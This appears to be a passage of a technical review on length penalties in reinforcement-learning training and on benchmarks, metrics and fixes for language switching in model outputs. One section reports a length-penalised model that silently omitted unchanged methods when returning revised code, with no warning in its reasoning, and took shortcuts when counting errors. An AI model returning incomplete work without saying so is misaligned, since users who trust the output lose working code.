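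When every answer in a group is *correct*, length is again the only thing that distinguishes them. *EFRame* treats this as noise and uses simple right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies its length reward only to such groups, after an earlier stage of training for accuracy. This seems sensible, since the model already solves those problems reliably.

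Work from 2026 suggests that some forms of length control can improve accuracy or stability as well as reduce computation. *RPO* (2026) trains models on parts of their reasoning to save time. With a reward that accounts for length within each group, it was more accurate than GRPO and DAPO on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Without that reward, accuracy could fall.

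*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about sound. Under plain GRPO, its answers shrank almost to nothing. Adding rewards for good reasoning steps and a length penalty kept the length stable. Removing only the penalty made the answers grow until training became unstable. Rewarding reasoning steps encourages the model to write more of them, so the length penalty has to balance that reward.

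### What else a length penalty changes

In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of such a penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 2,400 maths problems, using a variant of GRPO with the reward

$$R = c\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell - \mu}{s}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the answer's length including its chain of thought, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers in the group. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Even the longest correct answer earns at least 0.6, which is always more than a wrong answer earns. The researchers also did not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

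The strongest penalty cut output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, stayed about the same in the runs that were checked. The check used one answer per problem at each checkpoint, so it could have missed a moderate decline.

The penalized model took more shortcuts. In one task, it had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. The penalized model was right in 84. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When asked to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

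In another task, the model had to move one method out of a Python class and return the complete revised code. A more heavily penalized version often made the change correctly but stopped before the end of the class, leaving out later methods that needed no changes. Its performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed editing. They regard the omission as a mild form of laziness because the model made all the important edits. However, a user who pasted the result over the original file would lose working code, and the chain of thought contained no warning.

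The penalty also changed how models refused requests. On 2,500 prompts involving fraud and deception, short refusals without an explanation became more common in all three models tested, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, while refusals with an explanation became less common. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, so the penalty mostly made refusals shorter and did not clearly make the models safer.

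One change after training with the penalty was an improvement. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought was more likely than before to give the hint as a reason for the choice. More than half of this increase remained after they adjusted for length, so shorter reasoning can't explain all of it. They did not establish whether shorter reasoning explains any of it, and they could not find another cause. Earlier work had reported a decline, but it counted every mention of the hint, including those where the model said it would ignore the hint.

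On 100 ordinary chat requests, the researchers found no clear change in confident errors, confusion, tone or missing information, and they concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the training problems were all mathematical. Developers who use a length penalty on a larger model should test it on tasks that need a long answer, such as returning an entire file, because a maths benchmark would not reveal missing code.

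## Detecting language switches in a model's output

Language switches are harder to measure than answer length, which a short program can count exactly. A detector has to identify the language of each part of the answer and then decide whether that language belongs there. Detectors make mistakes at both steps, and when a model rarely switches languages, the mistakes can outnumber the real switches.

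*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes the fault at three scales. The whole response can be in the wrong language, as when Llama 3 70B answered a Japanese request for an article about rowing exercise entirely in English. A switch can also affect only some lines. Mixtral 8x7B began in Chinese a list of everyday uses for oil, then continued in German partway through the first item. A switch can also be a single word, as when Command R used the English word "would" mid-sentence in a Korean paragraph about digital citizenship.

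### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language. In the remaining 4,500, the user writes in English and asks for an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish". The models wrote at most 100 tokens per answer, at a temperature of 0.3.

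The first check splits each answer into lines and runs fastText, a small, fast language identifier, on every line of more than four words. The second looks for single words in the wrong language. It searches answers that should be in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Chinese for words from an English dictionary, and answers that should be in a Latin-script language for characters from any other script.

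An answer fails a check if it contains even one error. With $R$ as the set of all answers, $E_L$ as those with a wrong-language line and $E_W$ as those with a wrong-language word, the line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

and the language confusion pass rate is their harmonic mean:

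$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}$$

If a model gives 200 answers and 20 of them have a line in the wrong language, the line-level pass rate is 180/200, or 90%. If 9 of the remaining 180 answers have a word in the wrong language, the word-level pass rate is 171/180, or 95%. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 92.4%, which is higher than the share of answers with neither fault. That share is the product of the two rates, 171/200, or 85.5%.

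The harmonic mean is useful because the word-level rate can be high even when a model has failed almost completely. If 99 of 100 answers to Arabic prompts are in English, the word check covers only the one Arabic answer and may give a score of 100%. The harmonic mean is then 2%. Llama 3 70B has a listed word-level rate of 100% for Korean, although none of its Korean answers passed the line check, which left nothing for the word check to test.

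### Scores from 2024

The table gives pass rates in percent. The word-level column covers only the six languages in which the program searches for English words.

| Model | Lines, same-language prompts | Lines, English prompts asking for another language | Words, same-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
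| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 |

Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models, but this affiliation matters little because the best models have such similar same-language scores. The improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 shows that a developer can nearly eliminate language switching on same-language prompts without making the model larger.

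Averages over languages hide most of the problem, and English-only tests can miss it entirely. Llama 3 passed on 100% of English prompts and 98.3% of Spanish prompts, but on only 10% of Japanese prompts and none of the Korean ones.

Comparing the share of lines in the right language with the share of answers that passed shows whether a model writes whole answers in the wrong language or only parts of them. On same-language prompts, 47.3% of Llama 3's lines were in the right language and 46.0% of its answers passed, so the failed answers must have been almost entirely in the wrong language. On English prompts that asked for another language, 53.4% of lines were in the right language but only 30.3% of answers passed, so many of the failed answers were partly in the right language.

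Prompt difficulty also affects the results. GPT-4o passed the line check on more than 97% of the simpler English prompts but on only 82.1% of a set of complicated ones, such as a request to extract techniques from a text, write quiz questions about it and summarize it. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear relation to prompt length within this set, so task complexity is probably the cause. A test that uses only simple requests will underestimate how often users see language switches.

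### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark is still in use. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses its line-level pass rate to test whether the language of the examples in a prompt affects the language of the answer. But newer papers often measure something else, sometimes under the same name. *TLPO* (2026) defines the word-level pass rate as the share of all *words* that are in the right script. If 10 of 100 answers contain one wrong word each, and every answer has 200 words, the original word-level pass rate is 90% and the new one is 99.95%. (*TLPO* also reports the share of answers without any wrong word, which would be 90% here.) *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages each answer's share of wrong-language tokens or lines, so a single wrong word hardly affects its score either.

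Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested many of the leading models of 2025. They had the models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and counted the answers with at least one character from the wrong script. They used only sentences whose reference translation had no Latin letters, so they could treat any Latin letter as an error.

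| Model | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The Latin column probably overstates language switching, because a good translation might keep a brand name in Latin letters where the reference did not. Chinese and Japanese characters are much less likely to belong in these answers. Zhang and colleagues work with the team that develops Qwen, whose model did worst.

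The percentages are all consistent with a total of about 2,800 answers per model. GPT-5 Chat's 0.57% would then be 16 answers and DeepSeek's 0.67% would be 19, so there is no real difference between them. Qwen, with 64, is clearly worse. These numbers can't be compared with the 2024 pass rates, because translating a sentence is a different task from writing an essay.

### False alarms and misses

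English words appear legitimately in most languages. A Japanese user may ask for an article about "AI", and programmers write "Python" whatever language they speak. Marchisio and colleagues dropped capitalized words from their English dictionary because these are often names or acronyms. They also removed prompts about Western topics, such as American national parks, and prompts that call for code, equations, lists or one-word answers. These exclusions reduce false alarms, but they mean the benchmark doesn't measure language switching in help with coding or mathematics. A team whose users mostly ask for code needs its own prompts and a detector that skips code blocks but checks the surrounding explanation.

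Some false alarms remain. Zhang and colleagues decided against using the benchmark because its language identifier was sometimes wrong and because some of its prompts call for natural switching. Identifier errors may explain why GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the original Command R passed on only 92% to 94% of same-language prompts in Indonesian, compared with at least 98% in German. It would be odd for models from three companies to share this weakness. Indonesian and Malay are very similar, and a common version of fastText, which *CC-Tuning* (2025) also uses to check answers, distinguishes 176 languages. The identifier may be labeling some Indonesian lines as Malay. Reading a few dozen of the flagged answers would show whether this is happening.

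The word check also misses many switches. In a Korean answer it looks only for English, so a Russian or Chinese word can pass. In a Spanish answer it looks only for other scripts, so it can catch the two Chinese characters that one model used to finish a Spanish word, but not "however" in the same sentence. A three-word English heading above a Spanish paragraph passes both checks, since the line is too short for fastText and all its letters are Latin. Zhang and colleagues' count by script also misses switches between languages that share an alphabet.

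The test also skips everything after the first 100 tokens. How much text those 100 tokens cover depends on the tokenizer. If one model uses two tokens for a typical Korean word and another uses four, the test covers about 50 words from the first and 25 from the second, which gives the second model fewer chances to fail.

A script check can also report a language switch where there is none, because users sometimes write one language in another's alphabet. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is very common where people mix languages online, as when they type Hindi in Latin letters. A model that replies the same way is doing what the user wants, but a detector that checks for Hindi script would flag every word, so the test has to take the prompt into account.

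### Prompts that mix languages

If a prompt contains two languages, it may not be obvious which one the answer should use. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, looked at 335 real conversations in which users mixed Korean and English, and found that only 45 of the users had specified a language for the answer.

The OLA benchmark tests whether models answer prompts that mix two languages in the language the user expects. Its simple prompts use the grammar of one language with some noun phrases from the other, such as an English question about why people do a "warm-up set", with that phrase in Korean. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language, and people expect the answers to these prompts in that language. The complex prompts combine an instruction in one language with a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean what an English passage means probably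 wants a Korean answer, but someone who asks in Korean for a revision of an English draft wants English.

GPT-4o generated the mixed prompts, and native speakers of both languages judged which language they would expect in reply. Oh and colleagues kept prompts on which at least two annotators agreed, leaving 258 simple prompts with English grammar and 279 with Korean grammar. They scored each answer by using fastText to identify the language of every sentence and taking the most common one, so a stray word in another language did not count as a failure.

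On the simple prompts with English grammar, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English in only 21.7% of cases and GPT-5.1 in only 24.4%. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older and smaller model, did so in 75.2%. With the languages reversed, all five tested models answered in Korean at least 97% of the time. On the complex prompts with a Korean instruction and an English text, they used the expected language in 60% to 78% of answers.

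The models could write in the right language, since they nearly always did when the prompt specified it. Their choice of language seems to depend partly on superficial features. When Korean words were inserted into prompts with English grammar, a Korean answer was more likely if more of the letters were Korean or if the last word was Korean. The alphabet can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 also answered in English only 16.9% of the time when the inserted words were Indonesian, which uses the same alphabet as English.

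The annotators mostly cared which language the model answered in, though a bilingual user might be happy with either. For over 92% of the simple prompts, they said that an answer in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time. But the prompts are synthetic, and Oh and colleagues did not have annotators confirm the expected language for the Chinese and Indonesian versions.

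Stating the rule in the system prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the simple prompts with English grammar from 21.7% to 96.5%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. Oh and colleagues also ran DPO on OLMo 3.1 32B with 1,079 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was in the matrix language. Its score rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on the same simple prompts, but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% on one of the two kinds of complex prompt.

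OLA is most relevant to the effects of preference tuning because Oh and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo from successive training stages. For this comparison, they counted how many answers to the simple prompts contained characters from an unrelated script, such as Cyrillic, Japanese or Arabic. In one Korean answer, the model wrote most of the Russian word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters, with a Korean syllable in the middle.

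| OLMo 32B version | Prompts with Korean grammar | Prompts with English grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| After SFT | 1.88% | 0.64% |
| After SFT and DPO | 7.77% | 3.45% |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | 10.25% | 3.45% |

Each percentage is based on roughly 800 answers. The rate rose at least fourfold between SFT and DPO in both columns, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. The further rise after RLVR appears in only one column and could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues excluded Chinese characters from the count because Korean sometimes uses them legitimately, so the table would not include a fault like the Chinese word in the basil answer.

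### Why longer answers contain more switches

These are rates per answer, and they would rise even if DPO had only made the answers longer, because every extra token is another chance to switch. If the chance of a switch is $q$ at each token, the chance of at least one in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If the probability $q$ of a switch at each token is 1 in 100,000, the chance that an answer contains at least one switch is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 1.0% for 1,000 tokens and 9.5% for 10,000. A benchmark that stops after 100 tokens can therefore report a tenth of the rate that users see in answers of 1,000 tokens.

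Longer answers could easily explain part of OLMo's rise from 1.88% to 7.77%, but to explain all of it, answers after DPO would have to be more than four times as long as those after SFT.

An audit should therefore report a rate per token as well as per answer. One way to calculate the rate per token is to divide the number of answers that contain a switch by the total number of tokens before each answer's first switch, counting all the tokens in answers without one. Counting every word in the wrong language would be misleading because one switch makes another more likely. In a small sample from Command R, five of 15 answers contained all nine switches. False alarms also become more common as answers get longer, since the language identifier has more lines to misclassify.

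### How many answers to sample

A developer who finds no language switches in about 3,000 answers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none in $N$ answers would be $0.999^N$, which falls to 5% when $N$ is about 3,000. In general, finding no switches in $N$ answers gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/N$ on the rate. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.00% on roughly 2,800 translations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.11%.

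Establishing the same limit takes about 4,750 answers if one of them contains a switch, and about 6,300 if two do. The developer should choose the sample size in advance, because adding answers until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. A larger sample also gives a good model a better chance of passing. A model that switches in 1 answer in 2,000 would still show at least one switch in 3,000 answers 78% of the time.

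The limit applies only to the mix of prompts in the sample. If 3,000 answers are spread evenly over 15 languages, each language has 200, and finding no switches in one language only puts the switching rate for that language below 1.5%. The Language Confusion Benchmark has 200 same-language prompts in English. If a model put a Chinese word into 1 in 500 of its English answers, there would be only a one-in-three chance of such an answer appearing in a run of those prompts.

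Ten answers to each of 300 prompts are less informative than one answer to each of 3,000, because some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger a switch. Repeated sampling is useful for studying a prompt already known to trigger switches. Zhang and colleagues sampled each of their coding prompts ten times to detect switches more reliably.

The detector's errors also affect the sample size. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of answers, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 false alarms and perhaps three real switches. Someone who reads the language can sort these out in a few minutes. To estimate how many switches the detector misses, one can plant wrong-language words in 100 clean answers and run it on them. If it flags 80, then 3,000 apparently clean answers count as only 2,400, and the upper limit on the switch rate is 1 in 800.

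Showing that a training step changed the rate of a rare fault takes far more data than bounding that rate. A developer needs about 23,500 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can measure switching with less work by adding up, at every position in an answer, the probability of all tokens in the wrong script, whether or not the model chose one. The sum over the whole answer is the expected number of switches, and it can reveal an increase before any wrong word appears. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related measure, the total probability of tokens in the right language among the ten most likely candidates. An estimate of what users will see has to use probabilities that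 reflect the product's temperature and any cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. This method also can't tell English from Spanish, because they share a script.

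## Language switching in final answers

Preference tuning makes some models switch languages more often. The evidence is good that it causes stray words and characters from other languages, but much weaker that it causes answers entirely in the wrong language, which come mostly from tuning on too much English. Some well-known public cases were caused by faults in the software that ran the model, not by training.

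### The Command R experiment

Marchisio and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by tuning one model, the 35-billion-parameter base version of Command R, in several ways. In one series, they applied SFT on public English data and then preference tuning on English data. In a second series, they added other languages, mostly through machine translation. These languages made up 10% of the SFT data and half of the preference data.

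The table gives line-level and word-level pass rates, in percent, on the Language Confusion Benchmark. The word-level rates cover only the six languages in which the program checks for stray English words.

| Version of Command R | Lines, same-language prompts | Lines, English prompts asking for another language | Words, same-language prompts | Words, English prompts asking for another language |
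|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Base, five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT, then preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

The first row understates the base model's ability to answer in the right language, because the model often translated non-English instructions instead of answering them. With five worked examples in the prompt, none in the language under test, it almost always stayed in the right language. English-only SFT lowered that rate by about 21 points, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5.

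The effect of English SFT also varied by language, which the averages don't show. Compared with the base model prompted without examples, English SFT lowered the line-level rate by 21 to 41 points in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish. It raised the rate by 14 to 22 points in Chinese, Indonesian and Italian, perhaps because the model had stopped translating its instructions.

Preference tuning did more harm than SFT when it came to stray words. Based on the published rates, about 25 of 590 same-language answers contained a stray English word after English SFT, compared with about 55 of 560 after preference tuning. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Longer answers can't easily explain it either, because the benchmark stops every answer at 100 tokens, and the SFT model's answers would have had to be less than half as long as the preference-tuned model's.

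The fall from 95.5% to 93.4% with multilingual data is less convincing. About 38 answers out of 890 contained stray words before preference tuning and 51 did after, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the extra cases were in Korean and Russian. When Marchisio and colleagues ran the finished Command R through the same test five times, its word-level rate varied between 95.1% and 96.5% from sampling alone.

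The evidence is firmer for prompts written in English that asked for an answer in another language. For these, the word-level rate fell in all six languages after multilingual preference tuning. Part of this fall may be a selection effect. Preference tuning also raised the share of answers that passed the line check from 78.2% to 89.4%, so the word check now covered some answers that would previously have been wholly or partly in English. Those may be the answers most likely to contain an English word.

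That rise in the line-level rate is a benefit. Under both recipes, preference tuning made the model better at obeying instructions such as "Reply in Turkish", probably because it improved instruction following in general. The same training step can therefore reduce one kind of language switching while increasing another.

Command R is only one model, but Oh and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they compared OLMo checkpoints. The share of answers containing characters from an unrelated script rose at least fourfold from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint.

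### Why preference tuning might add stray words

Marchisio and colleagues offer an explanation in an appendix and say it needs more work. It builds on an earlier finding by other researchers that DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can keep falling while both answers become less likely.

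Suppose that at one position the preferred word has a probability of 60%, the rejected word 39%, and all other words together 1%, and that training changes these to 55%, 20% and 25%. The loss has fallen because the preferred word is now 2.75 times as likely as the rejected one, up from about 1.5 times. But the probability of some other word has risen from 1% to 25%, and the training pair doesn't determine which word that will be. If the preference data consist mostly of common English words, the probability could shift to rare tokens, including those of other languages.

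This account fits the OLMo result, where Cyrillic or Arabic characters appeared in Korean and English answers. It fits the Command R result less well, because the stray words there were English words in Russian or Chinese answers, and a model that had become less likely to use common English words in general should have produced fewer of them. English preference data may instead have made English phrasing more likely everywhere. We would then expect the higher word-level rate seen under the multilingual recipe (93.4% against 90.9%), although the multilingual SFT data may account for some of the difference.

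A developer could test both accounts directly by taking a fixed set of half-finished answers and measuring the total probability of wrong-language tokens at the next position at intervals during preference tuning. If the first account is right, that total should rise while the probabilities of both answers in each training pair fall. If the rise is limited to English tokens, the second account is more likely.

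### English-heavy tuning data

The largest changes between a base model and its finished version involve whole answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B passed the line check on 97.5% of same-language prompts, compared with 48.3% for the Instruct version. For Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 94.8% to 46.0% overall and from 100% to zero in Korean. The rate rose from 86.3% to 98.6% for Command R and from 82.1% to 99.2% for Command R+.

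All of these models had both SFT and preference tuning, so having preference tuning can't explain why two got much worse and two got better. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that the Llama models had English-centric tuning. They infer this from the pattern and from their own English-only runs, but this evidence doesn't show which stage of Llama's training made the models worse. In their own runs, it was mostly SFT.

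An SFT mixture with only 10% non-English data was enough to raise Command R's line-level rate on same-language prompts to 98.3%. It did not reduce stray words (the word-level rate was 95.5% with multilingual SFT and 96.2% with English SFT). It also made almost no difference when the prompt was in English and asked for another language (78.2% against 78.3%), presumably because those prompts mainly test whether the model follows English instructions.

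Changing the prompt can reduce language switching without retraining the model, but it can also backfire. Adding one worked example to Command R's prompt raised its line-level pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9% on English prompts that asked for another language. But on same-language prompts the rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%, and it was lowest for English, at 5.5%. The example was in a different language from the user's prompt, and the model seems to have copied the example's language.

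Putting the language request in its own sentence is safer. Command R passed on about 86% of prompts that began or ended with an instruction like "Reply in French", but on 69% of those that included the request in the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Placement made little difference for GPT-4 and Command R+.

### Where in a sentence a switch happens

A model can switch languages only where a word from the wrong language has some chance of coming next. Marchisio and colleagues looked for these positions in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts. For each of the 1,500 tokens, they recorded the number of tokens the sampler was choosing from and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible.

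At the nine positions where the model switched to English, the average entropy was 1.228, compared with 0.356 elsewhere, and the sampler had an average of 3.56 tokens to choose from, compared with 1.61. In one case the English word "called" was the third most likely token, with a 22% chance. The model was no more uncertain overall in answers that contained switches than in those that didn't (0.353 against 0.365), so its uncertainty rose at particular positions rather than throughout the answer.

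Nine positions is a very small sample, and part of the result follows from how sampling works. A sampler can pick the third most likely token only where it has at least three to choose from, so positions where it made an unlikely choice will tend to have high entropy, whatever the language. It would be better to compare the switches with positions where the model picked an unlikely *Chinese* word. The numbers do support the idea that many switches happen when the sampler picks an unlikely token from several reasonable candidates. Marchisio and colleagues also suspect that some words in other languages are too rare in training for the model to give them a high enough probability, so an English word can be picked instead, but they haven't tested this.

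The sampler's settings decide whether such a candidate can be drawn. Most services use nucleus sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, and draws from that group. In an invented example from the paper, the text so far is "the quick brown", and the candidates at temperature 1 are:

- "fox", 36.5%
- "dog", 21.0%
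- "cube", 15.6%
- the Chinese word for "fox", 14.1%
- "after", 12.8%

With $p = 0.75$ and temperature 1, the first three probabilities add up to 73.1%, just short of the threshold, so the Chinese word is included and has a 16% chance of being drawn. At temperature 0.5, they add up to 84.7%, so the Chinese word is excluded. Lowering $p$ to 0.7 at temperature 1 also excludes it.

The measured effect of temperature on Command R was large, but only near the top of the range. These are pass rates in percent, with $p = 0.75$:

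| Temperature | Words, same-language prompts | Words, English prompts asking for another language | Lines, same-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 98.7 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 98.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 96.8 |

The paper's text gives a rate of 83.5% for temperature 1, but the six languages in its table average 86.5%. Japanese and Chinese had the lowest rates at that temperature, about 75%. Temperature had much less effect on how often whole lines were in the wrong language.

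Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 removed more than half of the stray-word failures on same-language prompts. At temperature zero, 2.8% of answers still contained a stray word, about three quarters of the rate at 0.3. In those answers the English word was the most probable token, so a sampler setting can remove it only by blocking that token. Always taking the top token also tends to produce repetitive text.

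Lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.5 helped a little (from 96.3% to 97.6%). But 0.75 is already a tight cutoff. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values for its Claude models. With a cutoff that loose, the model can sample many more unlikely tokens, so a high temperature could do more harm than it did in these tests.

Marchisio and colleagues also tried beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable overall. With ten continuations, the word-level rate on same-language prompts rose from 97.8% to 99.0%, but generation took much more computation. The line-level rate on English prompts that asked for another language fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. They still rate beam search above nucleus sampling for those prompts, because sampling never got above 68.2%. That comparison is doubtful. Beam search with a single continuation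 and sampling at temperature 0 both pick the top token every time, so they should score the same, yet the paper lists 74.1% for beam search and 68.1% for sampling. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must explain the gap.

### Language features inside the model

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of an upcoming language switch in the model's internal state. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the internal state at one token into a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Some features respond almost only to one language. The researchers found these features by taking each feature's average activation on text in that language and subtracting its average on text in the others.

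In answers that switched to Chinese, the value of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch and was unusually high just before the first Chinese token. Subtracting the Chinese feature from the model's final-layer state at that point reduced the number of switches, and subtracting more reduced it further. Subtracting the English feature had little effect, so the reduction wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

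The final layer's state determines the next token almost directly, so a high value for the Chinese feature there shows little more than that the model is about to write Chinese. The feature's gradual climb is more informative, because a monitor might use it to catch some switches a few tokens early. It is still unknown why the feature climbs in an English or Thai answer.

Their remedy, SASFT, adds a term to the SFT loss:

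$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the value of an unwanted language's feature $s$ at a token of text in language $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the feature's average value on text in that language. If the Chinese feature averages −2 on English text, an English token where it reaches 1 adds a penalty of 3, and one where it is −4 adds none. The penalty on the Chinese feature does not apply to Chinese text. The training adjusts several layers, which worked better than adjusting one, and adds no computation when the model is in use.

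Deng and colleagues compared SASFT with ordinary SFT, SFT followed by a round of GRPO that rewarded words in the right language, and SFT with a loss that directly penalized the probability of unwanted tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to each language after training on their larger datasets.

| Model and language switched to | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | SFT with token penalty | SASFT |
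|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Russian | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Korean | 3.45 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Russian | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Korean | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

SASFT cut switching by more than half in most tests, although the two reductions for Chinese shown here are 43% and 47%. Deng and colleagues report that scores on multilingual benchmarks stayed level or improved. GRPO had almost no effect on switching in the Gemma models but cut Llama 3.1 8B's switches to Chinese and Russian by 55%. One possible reason for the weak results is that switches are too rare for GRPO to learn from. If 0.74% of answers switch, a group of eight answers to the same prompt has a 94% chance of containing no switch, so GRPO usually has no switched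 answer to compare with the others.

The method requires sparse autoencoders for the model being studied. Public ones exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but the researchers had to train their own for Qwen3. They also detected switches by writing system, so the results don't cover English words in a Spanish answer.

A stray foreign word in a finished model's answer does not, by itself, show that preference tuning caused it. The models in the SFT column were trained from base models without preference tuning, and they still switched languages. The amount of SFT data also affected the rate. Gemma 2 2B switched to Korean in 3.45% of answers after training on 210,000 examples, nearly half of them Korean, and in 1.06% after training on 110,000 examples with about the same share of Korean.

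### Faults in the serving software

In late August 2025, some users who wrote to Claude in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A user might see the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic traced the problem to a configuration error made on 25 August on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely in context. The same fault caused obvious syntax errors in code.

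The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. The same models didn't have the problem on other companies' platforms. This is good evidence that training, including RLHF, didn't cause it, since Sonnet 4 had the same training wherever it ran.

Anthropic took more than a week to fix the bug. The decline hadn't shown up in its benchmarks, partly because Claude often recovers after an isolated mistake, so an answer with one Thai word can still be correct. Two other bugs with different symptoms were active at the same time, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which is an easy precaution for any team that serves a model.

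Another of the bugs shows that tests at temperature zero can be unreliable. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the routine that finds the most probable tokens. The routine returned wrong results only for some batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

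OpenAI had a similar failure earlier. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began producing nonsense, which some users described as a mixture of Spanish and English. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug in the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. Low-level programs returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips.

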